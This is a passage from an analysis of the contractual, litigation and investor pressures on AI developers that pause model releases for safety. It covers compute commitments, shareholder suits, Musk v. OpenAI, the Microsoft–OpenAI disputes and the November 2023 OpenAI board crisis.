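The bills may be more flexible than the table shows. Anthropic signed these contracts because customers wanted more than it could supply, but Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Cape Fear Advisors says that Anthropic secures space early for its own leased data centres and puts off ordering chips until it knows what it needs. Most of the conditional or terminable commitments also fall due after the first year,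 when a long pause would start to strain its finances. If the second year's bill stayed at the first year's level, Anthropic would finish the two-year cases with about $120 billion and $62 billion instead of $73 billion and $15 billion.

This is a good reply for ordinary business risk, but Amodei was talking about customers wanting less than expected. Two years without a new model while rivals keep improving theirs would probably be worse than a 10th-percentile year.

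Anthropic could also move chips from training to safety research or to serving existing customers, because it manages its compute as one interchangeable pool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). That would make the pause more useful but not much cheaper.

Anthropic could bring in money during a pause by reselling the capacity, if its contracts permit it. That is hard to know because large parts of the commercial agreements it filed are blacked out. Compute is scarce enough that Anthropic would probably find buyers, but those able to take such large amounts are mostly other AI developers. Renting to them would help rivals go faster while Anthropic paused for safety. If the rivals had paused too, they would have little use for more training capacity, and the resale price would fall.

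The remaining option is to renegotiate. Google and Amazon have reason to accept smaller or later payments because, as shareholders, they would lose a lot if Anthropic failed. Suppliers that raised money to build for one customer are less able to do this. Oracle, for example, raised $20 billion and then said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It will have to repay anything it borrowed even if OpenAI wants fewer machines.

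OpenAI also had to give something up to get concessions from Microsoft, even while other companies were competing for OpenAI's business. Anthropic would be in a weaker position if it asked Google for relief during a pause, because its revenue would be falling and it would have few alternatives. Google could put pressure on Anthropic without making a threat, simply by asking when the next model was coming out.

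## Lawsuits and threats to sue

A developer that pauses may also have to defend the decision in court. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for a year and its shares fell by half, some shareholders would probably sue, and a large backer could threaten to. A claim with very little chance of success could still influence the directors, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner.

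### Who can sue, and on what ground

Anyone who brings a lawsuit needs *standing*, a stake in the dispute that the law recognises. In the United States, who has standing depends on the claim.

| Claim | Who can usually bring it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The other party, such as a cloud provider | The developer broke a promise in the contract |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf | Directors acted disloyally, in bad faith or very carelessly |
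| Breach of charitable trust | A state attorney general, and sometimes a director or donor | Someone used charitable money for another purpose |
| Securities claims | People who bought or sold the company's securities | The company misled investors about something important |

A cloud provider's best claim is breach of contract, because the judge doesn't have to consider whether the developer's decision was wise. If OpenAI promises to sell a product only through Azure and then sells it through Amazon, Microsoft mainly has to show what the promise meant and that OpenAI broke it. But to sue over a late model, a provider would need a contract that promised the model by a specific date.

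*Fiduciary duty* is the directors' legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Shareholders usually enforce it through a *derivative* suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies register, presume that directors acted in good faith and on good information, and seldom overrule a decision just because it lost money. A director would be fairly safe delaying a model because of a worrying test result, but not delaying it to help a rival in which they owned shares.

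Charitable trust law matters for OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company. State authorities normally enforce charitable trusts, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* explains. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that California lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director.

Anthropic has been more exposed to securities claims since it sold shares to the public in November. Buyers can sue if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission, and its directors are personally liable unless they can show they took reasonable care. Claims about misleading investors sometimes succeed. According to Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026), a judge mostly upheld a jury's verdict against Elon Musk in a suit by Twitter investors,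 who said he had tried to manipulate the share price before his takeover.

A developer can reduce the risk that investors will sue over a pause by telling them in advance that it may hold back models for safety, since they can't easily claim later that they were surprised. But if it advertises its caution and then quietly skips its safety tests, those statements could support a claim against it.

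### OpenAI's investors before 2025

Between 2019 and 2025 OpenAI's investors had little to sue over. They held interests in a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled, and OpenAI's charter stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). The subsidiary's operating agreement stated that the mission took precedence over profit and that the company might never make a profit, and it advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

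These warnings had legal force because the subsidiary was a limited liability company, whose owners can largely write their own rules. Delaware law lets such a company's operating agreement reduce or remove the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe investors. This subsidiary's agreement allowed the board to sacrifice profit for safety, even if an investor complained. The warnings would not have prevented a suit for fraud or for breach of a specific promise, such as Microsoft's licence.

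Some investors considered suing over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. They couldn't vote the directors out, but Confino noted that they might withhold future funding, if their agreements allowed it, and that Microsoft could withhold compute. Those commercial threats were probably stronger than the threat to sue.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave investors ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider shareholders' financial interests. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained an exception that requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. An investor who sued over a delay that OpenAI attributed to safety would probably have to argue that safety wasn't the real reason.

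### Suing a public benefit corporation

Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and don't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A three-month pause after an alarming test would almost certainly meet this standard, as would many decisions to release a model despite some doubts.

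Only shareholders can sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the company's stated purpose, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If a company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they make up less than 2%. Someone injured by a model might sue Anthropic for the injury, but could not sue its directors for neglecting that purpose.

Listing therefore greatly lowers the threshold for suing. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June, 2% was worth about $19.3 billion, so hardly anyone except its largest investors could have sued over the balance. Since the listing, about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83 would be enough. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it is worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation The Next Web gives. Microsoft owns roughly 27% and can meet that threshold alone, but an employee with a few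 million dollars of shares can't.

So while a public benefit corporation is private, mostly only its big backers can meet the threshold to sue. Once its shares are publicly traded, pension funds that want more profit and activists who want more caution can sue too. The threshold doesn't apply to a shareholder who accuses a director of something else, such as self-dealing.

### Why a weak claim can still work

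A defendant who cares only about money should settle when

demand < chance of losing × damages + cost of defence

Suppose a developer delays a model for six months and an investor claims $2 billion in damages. The developer's lawyers put the chance of losing at 3%, so the expected loss is $60 million. Defending the case would cost another $25 million, even if the developer won, because American courts usually leave each side to pay its own lawyers. Settling for less than $85 million would therefore cost the developer less, on average, than fighting.

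The cost of defending a lawsuit varies widely. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed, for the second time, a case in which xAI, Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). OpenAI then asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). That case never reached trial, and one with years of document searches and weeks of testimony would cost far more.

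The investor would have to pay lawyers too. If that cost $20 million and the investor agreed about the odds, it could expect to gain $40 million by going to court, so its threat would be believable. If it put its chance of winning at only 0.5%, it would expect to lose $10 million, and a developer that knew this could ignore the threat. But the developer often can't tell how the investor sees the odds, or whether it has some other reason to sue.

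Besides lawyers' bills and damages, fighting a lawsuit can delay a share sale and lead to the disclosure of private papers. The next table adds these two effects to the same invented case.

| Developer's cost of fighting | $ million | Does it pay even if it wins? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing × damages | 60 | No |
| Lawyers | 25 | Yes |
| Delay to a share sale | 100 | Yes |
| Disclosure of private papers | 15 | Yes |
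| Total | 200 | |

The developer would now save money by settling for anything under $200 million. It bears $140 million of that $200 million even if it is completely in the right.

A long lawsuit can make it harder for a developer to raise money, because new investors may wait for the verdict or demand a lower price. It can also expose private information through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A developer's emails might show competitors what it pays for chips, or show customers what its executives think of them. Suing can embarrass the side that sues, too. Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

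Directors may prefer to settle a lawsuit even when the company would do better to fight it. A director is very unlikely to lose personal savings over a safety pause, because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies buy insurance for their directors. But settling uses the company's money to remove that small risk, along with the prospect of days of hostile questioning under oath.

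The investor might ask for a change in conduct instead of money. Suppose it offers to drop the case if the developer releases the model two months early, without the last safety tests. Fighting would cost $200 million, so under the formula the directors should give in if they value those tests at $150 million and fight if they value them at $300 million.

The formula leaves out good reasons to resist. A developer that pays once may attract more claims. A backer that sues also damages its own investment. Microsoft, for example, owns 27% of OpenAI, so it would in effect bear $27 million of every $100 million it won from the company.

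### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's suit against OpenAI is the fullest test so far of what a lawsuit can do to a frontier developer. By the time he sued, he was a former donor with a competing company, so he was not a typical backer. But his company SpaceX has since become one of Anthropic's main suppliers, which makes his willingness to sue relevant to Anthropic too.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. By OpenAI's count, Musk originally made 26 claims, and four against OpenAI remained in April 2026. He dropped two fraud claims just before the trial. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the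 breach of trust.

Someone who accepts a gift for a particular charitable purpose may have to use it for that purpose. Musk's lawyers argued that such a duty arose in 2015, when Altman asked Musk for money. Musk had replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Altman later described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the defence answered that these exchanges were too vague to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent the donations years earlier. The defence also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth roughly $200 billion.

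Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited a November 2017 journal entry when she let the case go to trial. In it, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later. To support their claim against Microsoft, Musk's lawyers relied on a March 2018 email in which the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, questioned whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans. GeekWire reported that Scott testified he had been thinking of another donor, Reid Hoffman.

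#### What Musk asked for

In November 2024 Musk asked the court to block an early version of OpenAI's restructuring. The judge refused but offered a trial, which Musk's lawyer accepted, according to Law360. OpenAI later argued that Musk had not tried to stop the revised plan before it took effect in October 2025.

In January 2026 Musk told the court that he wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. His expert had multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that the expert attributed to Musk's contributions. Including Microsoft's alleged gains, the total was as much as $134 billion, about 3,500 times what Musk had given. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives a higher figure.

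Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. He now wanted the money to go to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove both Altman and Brockman as officers, undo the restructuring, and keep authority over any "future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction". If the judge had agreed, a competitor might have been able to challenge OpenAI's releases for years.

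Musk's demand for money had a serious problem whether he or the charity received it. If he kept the money, he would be taking it from the charity he said he was protecting. Paying it to the charity would make the suit look like a derivative one, brought on the nonprofit's behalf, and the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring such a suit. OpenAI raised this second objection in its filing and accused him of changing his demands as part of a publicity campaign.

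#### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so they did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the nonprofit.

The time limit for suing was three years. Musk said he discovered the breach only in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. But in September 2020, almost four years before he filed the federal suit, he had written on Twitter that OpenAI seemed "essentially captured by Microsoft". In closing arguments, Microsoft's lawyer asked the jury to remember "one thing, the tweet".

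The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. She dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft, and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyer told the judge only that he was preserving the right to appeal. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

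It is unclear whether Musk filed that appeal. In late November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report, described his defeat without mentioning an appeal. xAI appealed in the separate trade-secret case, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI is due to face Musk's companies in court again in March 2027, when a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear a claim that OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September. Neither side disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell from the settlement how strong the claim was.

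### What Musk's suit changed

OpenAI kept its executives, its structure and its money. But the case had been pending for more than two years and had threatened both its restructuring and its plans to sell shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026). Days after the verdict, OpenAI was aiming to list in the autumn. It now plans to list in 2027, so the lawsuit can't have been the only obstacle.

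While Musk's suit was under way, OpenAI changed its restructuring plan to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI credits the change to negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That seems a likelier explanation than Musk's suit, because OpenAI needed their approval and the judge had already refused to help Musk. California's attorney general also declined to join his suit. Still, publicity from the suit may have made it harder for either official to approve the original plan.

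The clearest result is the release of internal documents, which supplied most of what outsiders know about Microsoft's early discounts to OpenAI. Because the jury decided only that the suit was filed too late, it is still unclear whether a donor who sued promptly could challenge a nonprofit AI laboratory's conversion.

The trial revealed little about safety decisions either. Each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety, but the judge repeatedly excluded evidence on the subject and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She told them that a court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

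The suit did not end in a settlement either, although the sums were large enough to make one attractive: even a 2% chance of losing $134 billion is an expected loss of about $2.7 billion. Most legal analysts thought the case was weak, according to Jeremy Kahn of Fortune. He was surprised that it reached trial, having long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point". The settlement formula works only if the plaintiff would drop the case for money. If Musk mainly wanted to hamper a competitor or remove Altman, as OpenAI's lawyers suggested, there may have been no sum that both sides would accept.

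### OpenAI's talk of an antitrust complaint

A developer can also threaten its backer. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. They considered running a public campaign and asking federal regulators to review the companies' contract, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. The Journal wrote that the executives saw this as a "nuclear option", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft*.

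At the time, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring, and the talks were going badly. A complaint to a regulator would have cost OpenAI much less than a lawsuit, because government lawyers would do most of the legal work and Microsoft would have to hand over its files.

But a complaint could easily have hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. An investigation might take years, while SoftBank could halve its planned investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. Microsoft would also have had less reason to cooperate. The people who described the discussions were anonymous, and somebody may have leaked them to pressure Microsoft without filing a complaint.

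Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement in September and a final one in October. No complaint to American regulators has become public. Microsoft made concessions but got a lot in return, so it is unclear whether the threat improved OpenAI's terms.

### Microsoft's threat over the Amazon deal

In March 2026, Microsoft considered going to court over several agreements that OpenAI and Amazon had signed the month before. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. One agreement made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running AI agents, but Microsoft's contract with OpenAI required customers to reach OpenAI's models through Azure.

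The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI over their cloud deal (Profit, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. Officially, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI understood its legal obligation.

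The dispute was over whether Frontier fell under Microsoft's exclusive right to host "stateless" requests, which need no memory of earlier ones. An agent that works on a task for hours has to remember what it has done, so OpenAI and Amazon could argue that Frontier was a different kind of service. Microsoft's executives thought this approach was technically unfeasible and would violate the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. That qualification suggests they weren't sure of winning.

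Frontier had not yet launched, and even a temporary court order could have delayed it. OpenAI and Microsoft were also about to face the jury in Musk's lawsuit as co-defendants, so it would have been a bad time for them to sue each other.

The companies were already negotiating, and on 27 April, 40 days after the newspaper's report, they announced a new agreement that let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. Foley confirms that Microsoft took no legal action. Microsoft gave up the exclusivity it had threatened to enforce in return for concessions on revenue sharing.

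Microsoft would have had to sue OpenAI to keep Frontier off Amazon's cloud, and it had a lot to lose from a lawsuit as well. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

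## The pressure on OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. The following Tuesday it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. No investor could vote on either decision, so Microsoft and the other backers had to rely on other kinds of influence. Much of the reporting at the time relied on unnamed sources with a stake in the outcome. The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit added sworn testimony and text messages from most of those involved.

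### What each side had

The directors had full legal control. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Helen Toner an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. McCauley testified that she had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors also had a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at their request, in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another.

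Microsoft supplied OpenAI's compute, had a licence to its models, and had delivered only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as cloud computing. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) estimated that Microsoft had also been planning to supply far more machines than the contract required. If so, it could have cut OpenAI's future supply considerably without breaching the contract. OpenAI could hardly have managed without Microsoft's money. It was taking in about $80 million a month but had lost $540 million the year before (Kahn, 2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*).

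OpenAI's employees, a little over 700 people, could leave. They also had a financial reason to want the crisis over, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Patel and Nishball estimated key employees' stakes at $10 million or more each. Kahn thought this sale gave the venture capital firms most of their leverage, because if the firms pulled out, employees would lose money and might threaten to quit unless Altman returned.

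### Friday and Saturday

The directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday evening that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired, according to GeekWire. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research and several other researchers.

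Nadella responded that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need". Patel and Nishball read this as a thinly veiled threat that Microsoft could do without OpenAI. The statement could also have been meant to reassure Microsoft's customers and shareholders, who had good reason to worry that day.

By Saturday the investors were organising, according to reports collected in The Verge's *More on the pressure for OpenAI's board to restore Sam Altman* (2023). The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital were helping to arrange Altman's return. Forbes reported that some investors were considering a plan to make the board's position "untenable" through a revolt by senior researchers, a lawsuit, and Microsoft withholding cloud credits. Fortune (2023) reported that investors were also reviewing possible new directors, including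 Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

Microsoft was also preparing an alternative. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the company had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary and could file them on Monday morning. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

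The board briefly explored its own alternative, a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled a call that weekend on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He opposed it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. Toner has denied both this and arranging the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute. She and Sutskever agree that the call took place. The talks did not lead to a merger.

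### Sunday and Monday

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman were back at OpenAI's offices, where executives including Murati were pressing the board to reinstate them (Fortune, 2023). Some of the negotiation became public only with the trial. According to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to "a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it didn't work and they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

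That night the board instead chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Shear had said publicly that he wanted to slow AI progress significantly. The board said in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Altman that the situation was "very bad" and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

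Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. Microsoft was also prepared to hire their colleagues, and Scott publicly promised to match their pay. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. That is about $33 million for each of 750 people, and nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

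According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. In his deposition he called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", which is plausible given the price. Microsoft also risked losing much of what it had already invested in OpenAI, and might still have owed OpenAI billions of dollars under their existing agreements, according to Fortune (2023).

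By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman and voted to fire him, also signed.

Murati's texts show how closely she was working with Microsoft. Early on Monday, she told Scott that "we" were close to having the board resign. Later she asked Nadella to publicly state his support for the OpenAI team, because she didn't want to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI. The texts support the 2023 reports that Microsoft was helping to organise Altman's return, but they don't show that Microsoft started the employees' revolt. Employees began resigning on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything.

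Nadella also publicly asked for changes at OpenAI. "Surprises are bad," he said on Monday, quoted in Jones (2023), *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*. He left open whether Microsoft would ask for a board seat.

### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith in a group text. The first public version of the exchange had most of the names blacked out, but the trial revealed many of them, as GeekWire reported.

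The best known objection was to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Scott's answer was "strong, strong no". Scott had suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, until Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. His reason was commercial, although the board governed a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity.

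Microsoft's executives also proposed about a dozen people for the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined in March 2024. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

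At least one candidate got a board seat despite doubts at Microsoft, although GeekWire described the exchange as something close to a "shadow veto". Altman proposed an initial board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Smith thought Summers was mercurial and "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it". Nadella asked for Summers' phone number, and Summers joined the board.

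Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Both points are fair, since Microsoft had no right to choose directors. But Altman was negotiating his own return at the time and asking OpenAI's largest investor which directors it would accept. It is unclear whether Greene would have joined the board without the objection, because the messages don't show how seriously the directors were considering her.

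That night OpenAI announced Altman's return with the three directors he had proposed. He did not rejoin the board until 2024.

### Did Microsoft threaten to withhold compute?

No public evidence shows that Microsoft threatened to withhold compute from OpenAI during these five days. The claim seems to have grown out of accounts of what Microsoft could have done. Forbes described a plan that other investors were considering, which would have required Microsoft to take part. Kahn wrote that Nadella "could threaten" to cut off computing power and suspend the next payment, and that this could badly damage OpenAI before its lawyers got to court. Musk argued in his complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, that OpenAI would be "effectively incapacitated" if Microsoft withheld its cloud. His lawyers had good reason to describe a threat there if they knew of one.

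Microsoft seems to have considered using the money it had not yet delivered to OpenAI as leverage. A magazine reporter with access to Microsoft's executives wrote that, on a video call on Friday, they discussed using the company's leverage to get Altman reappointed and to replace directors. That leverage included billions of dollars Microsoft had pledged but not yet paid. Much of this money was to come as computing, so a threat to withhold it would also have threatened OpenAI's future compute. Nobody has shown that Microsoft made this threat to the board, but the directors could have recognized the risk anyway, because newspapers were discussing it by Saturday.

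The "plan b" remark is the closest thing to a spoken threat from Microsoft. It is unclear from Altman's text what the plan was, but Microsoft announced the hiring offer within hours. So D'Angelo may have known before the board chose Shear that Altman could take OpenAI's staff to Microsoft.

| Means of pressure | Threatened | Discussed or feared | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's compute and unpaid money | No public evidence of a threat | Microsoft considered using the money; other investors considered a plan that relied on withheld credits | Microsoft kept supplying OpenAI |
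| Hiring by Microsoft | D'Angelo heard about a "plan b" | Nadella feared that staff would go to Google or xAI | Microsoft made the offer publicly, but Altman returned before the new group started work |
| Resignations | Nearly all the staff signed the letter | Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed | Brockman and a few researchers resigned |
| The share sale | Investors were threatening to pull out, by Kahn's account | Employees could have lost millions of dollars each | Altman returned before the sale was complete |
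| A lawsuit by investors | No public evidence of a formal demand | Several investors consulted lawyers | No investor appears to have sued |

The investors talked about suing the board, but only vaguely. Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* cited unnamed sources who said that some investors were working with legal advisers. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that several firms might share the cost of a lawsuit, but that it was unclear what they would accuse the directors of. Most had bought their stakes in April at a valuation of $29 billion, so the planned sale would have nearly tripled the value of those stakes on paper.

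Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made the venture firms' position worse. If the staff moved, Microsoft would get the people and already had rights to the models, while the venture firms would own part of a company with almost no employees. The backers all wanted Altman reinstated, but only Microsoft had a tolerable alternative.

Soon after the crisis, Toner said a lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The lawyer worked for OpenAI, so this isn't evidence of a threat from an investor.

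### Why the board gave way

The order of events suggests that Microsoft's hiring offer and the employees' letter influenced the board more than the earlier legal and financial pressure. The board had known since Saturday that investors might sue and that Microsoft might hold back credits, but it still refused on Sunday night to reinstate Altman. The offer and the letter came next, and the board gave way within two days. This isn't conclusive, because D'Angelo had been looking for a compromise on Sunday and the earlier pressure may have taken time to work.

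#### Staff departures

The threat of mass resignations was probably necessary to get Altman reinstated. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026), Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". He also said he had not been worried about losing his own shares. If only Altman, Brockman and a handful of researchers had left, OpenAI would have lost some of its best people but could have kept running under Murati or Shear.

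It is harder to explain why the other directors gave in. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Murati also texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want him in charge of AGI. She was arguing with them at the time, so she may have exaggerated their views. But if she was roughly right, resignations alone would not have been enough to make them give in.

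#### The hiring offer

Microsoft's offer to keep OpenAI's researchers together changed what their resignations would achieve. A director who thought AI was moving too fast might have accepted the end of OpenAI if the researchers had scattered and their work had slowed down. Patel and Nishball estimated that starting a new company would have delayed Altman's team by more than a year, partly because it would have struggled to find enough compute. They expected a delay of four to six months at Microsoft, even if the team could not use OpenAI's training data and code. The same people would have continued much the same work at an ordinary company, outside the nonprofit's control.

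The offer also made the letter easier to sign, because employees could threaten to resign without much risk to their income. They might have revolted anyway, since many had publicly supported Altman on Saturday night. But without one place where they could all go, some would probably have accepted offers elsewhere and others would have stayed. The board might then have held out longer or got a better compromise.

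#### Compute

Even if OpenAI had owned its data centres, Microsoft could have hired the staff, and the board would probably still have lost. Microsoft's ability to supply compute to the people who left therefore seems more important than its power to withhold compute from OpenAI. Kahn, writing on Sunday morning before the offer, expected the opposite and thought Microsoft's "whip hand" was essentially its cash. That cash may have been a secondary factor, because a director planning for OpenAI's future under Shear would have had to count on Microsoft continuing to pay.

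#### Lawsuits

The investors' threat to sue probably made the least difference. OpenAI's operating agreement stated that the mission came before profit, so the investors' claims were weak, and the directors had already withstood two days of reports about legal action. A suit could still have been expensive and unpleasant for the directors personally, and the prospect may have made resigning more attractive once they had lost the staff's support.

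#### The board's silence

The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. Nadella said he never got a specific reason for the dismissal, and called the board's handling "amateur city". By Saturday, according to Albergotti, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was telling employees that the dismissal had been a "breakdown in communication". The directors published nothing from Sutskever's memo. The magazine reporter wrote that they felt bound by confidentiality and were overwhelmed by the attention.

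The directors' case for dismissing Altman depended heavily on Murati, who had given Sutskever most of the screenshots in the memo. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise that "she was the wind". If Murati had defended the dismissal on Friday, far fewer employees might have signed a letter on Monday. Murati testified that she stood by her criticisms of Altman but that they were "completely management related".

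Releasing the memo might not have helped. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on second-hand information and had not checked several accusations with the people involved. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the directors weren't obviously friendly with Altman. Yet he said the final process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience, and he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". With better preparation, the board could have found out before Friday that its interim chief executive wouldn't defend the decision.

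### Candour and safety

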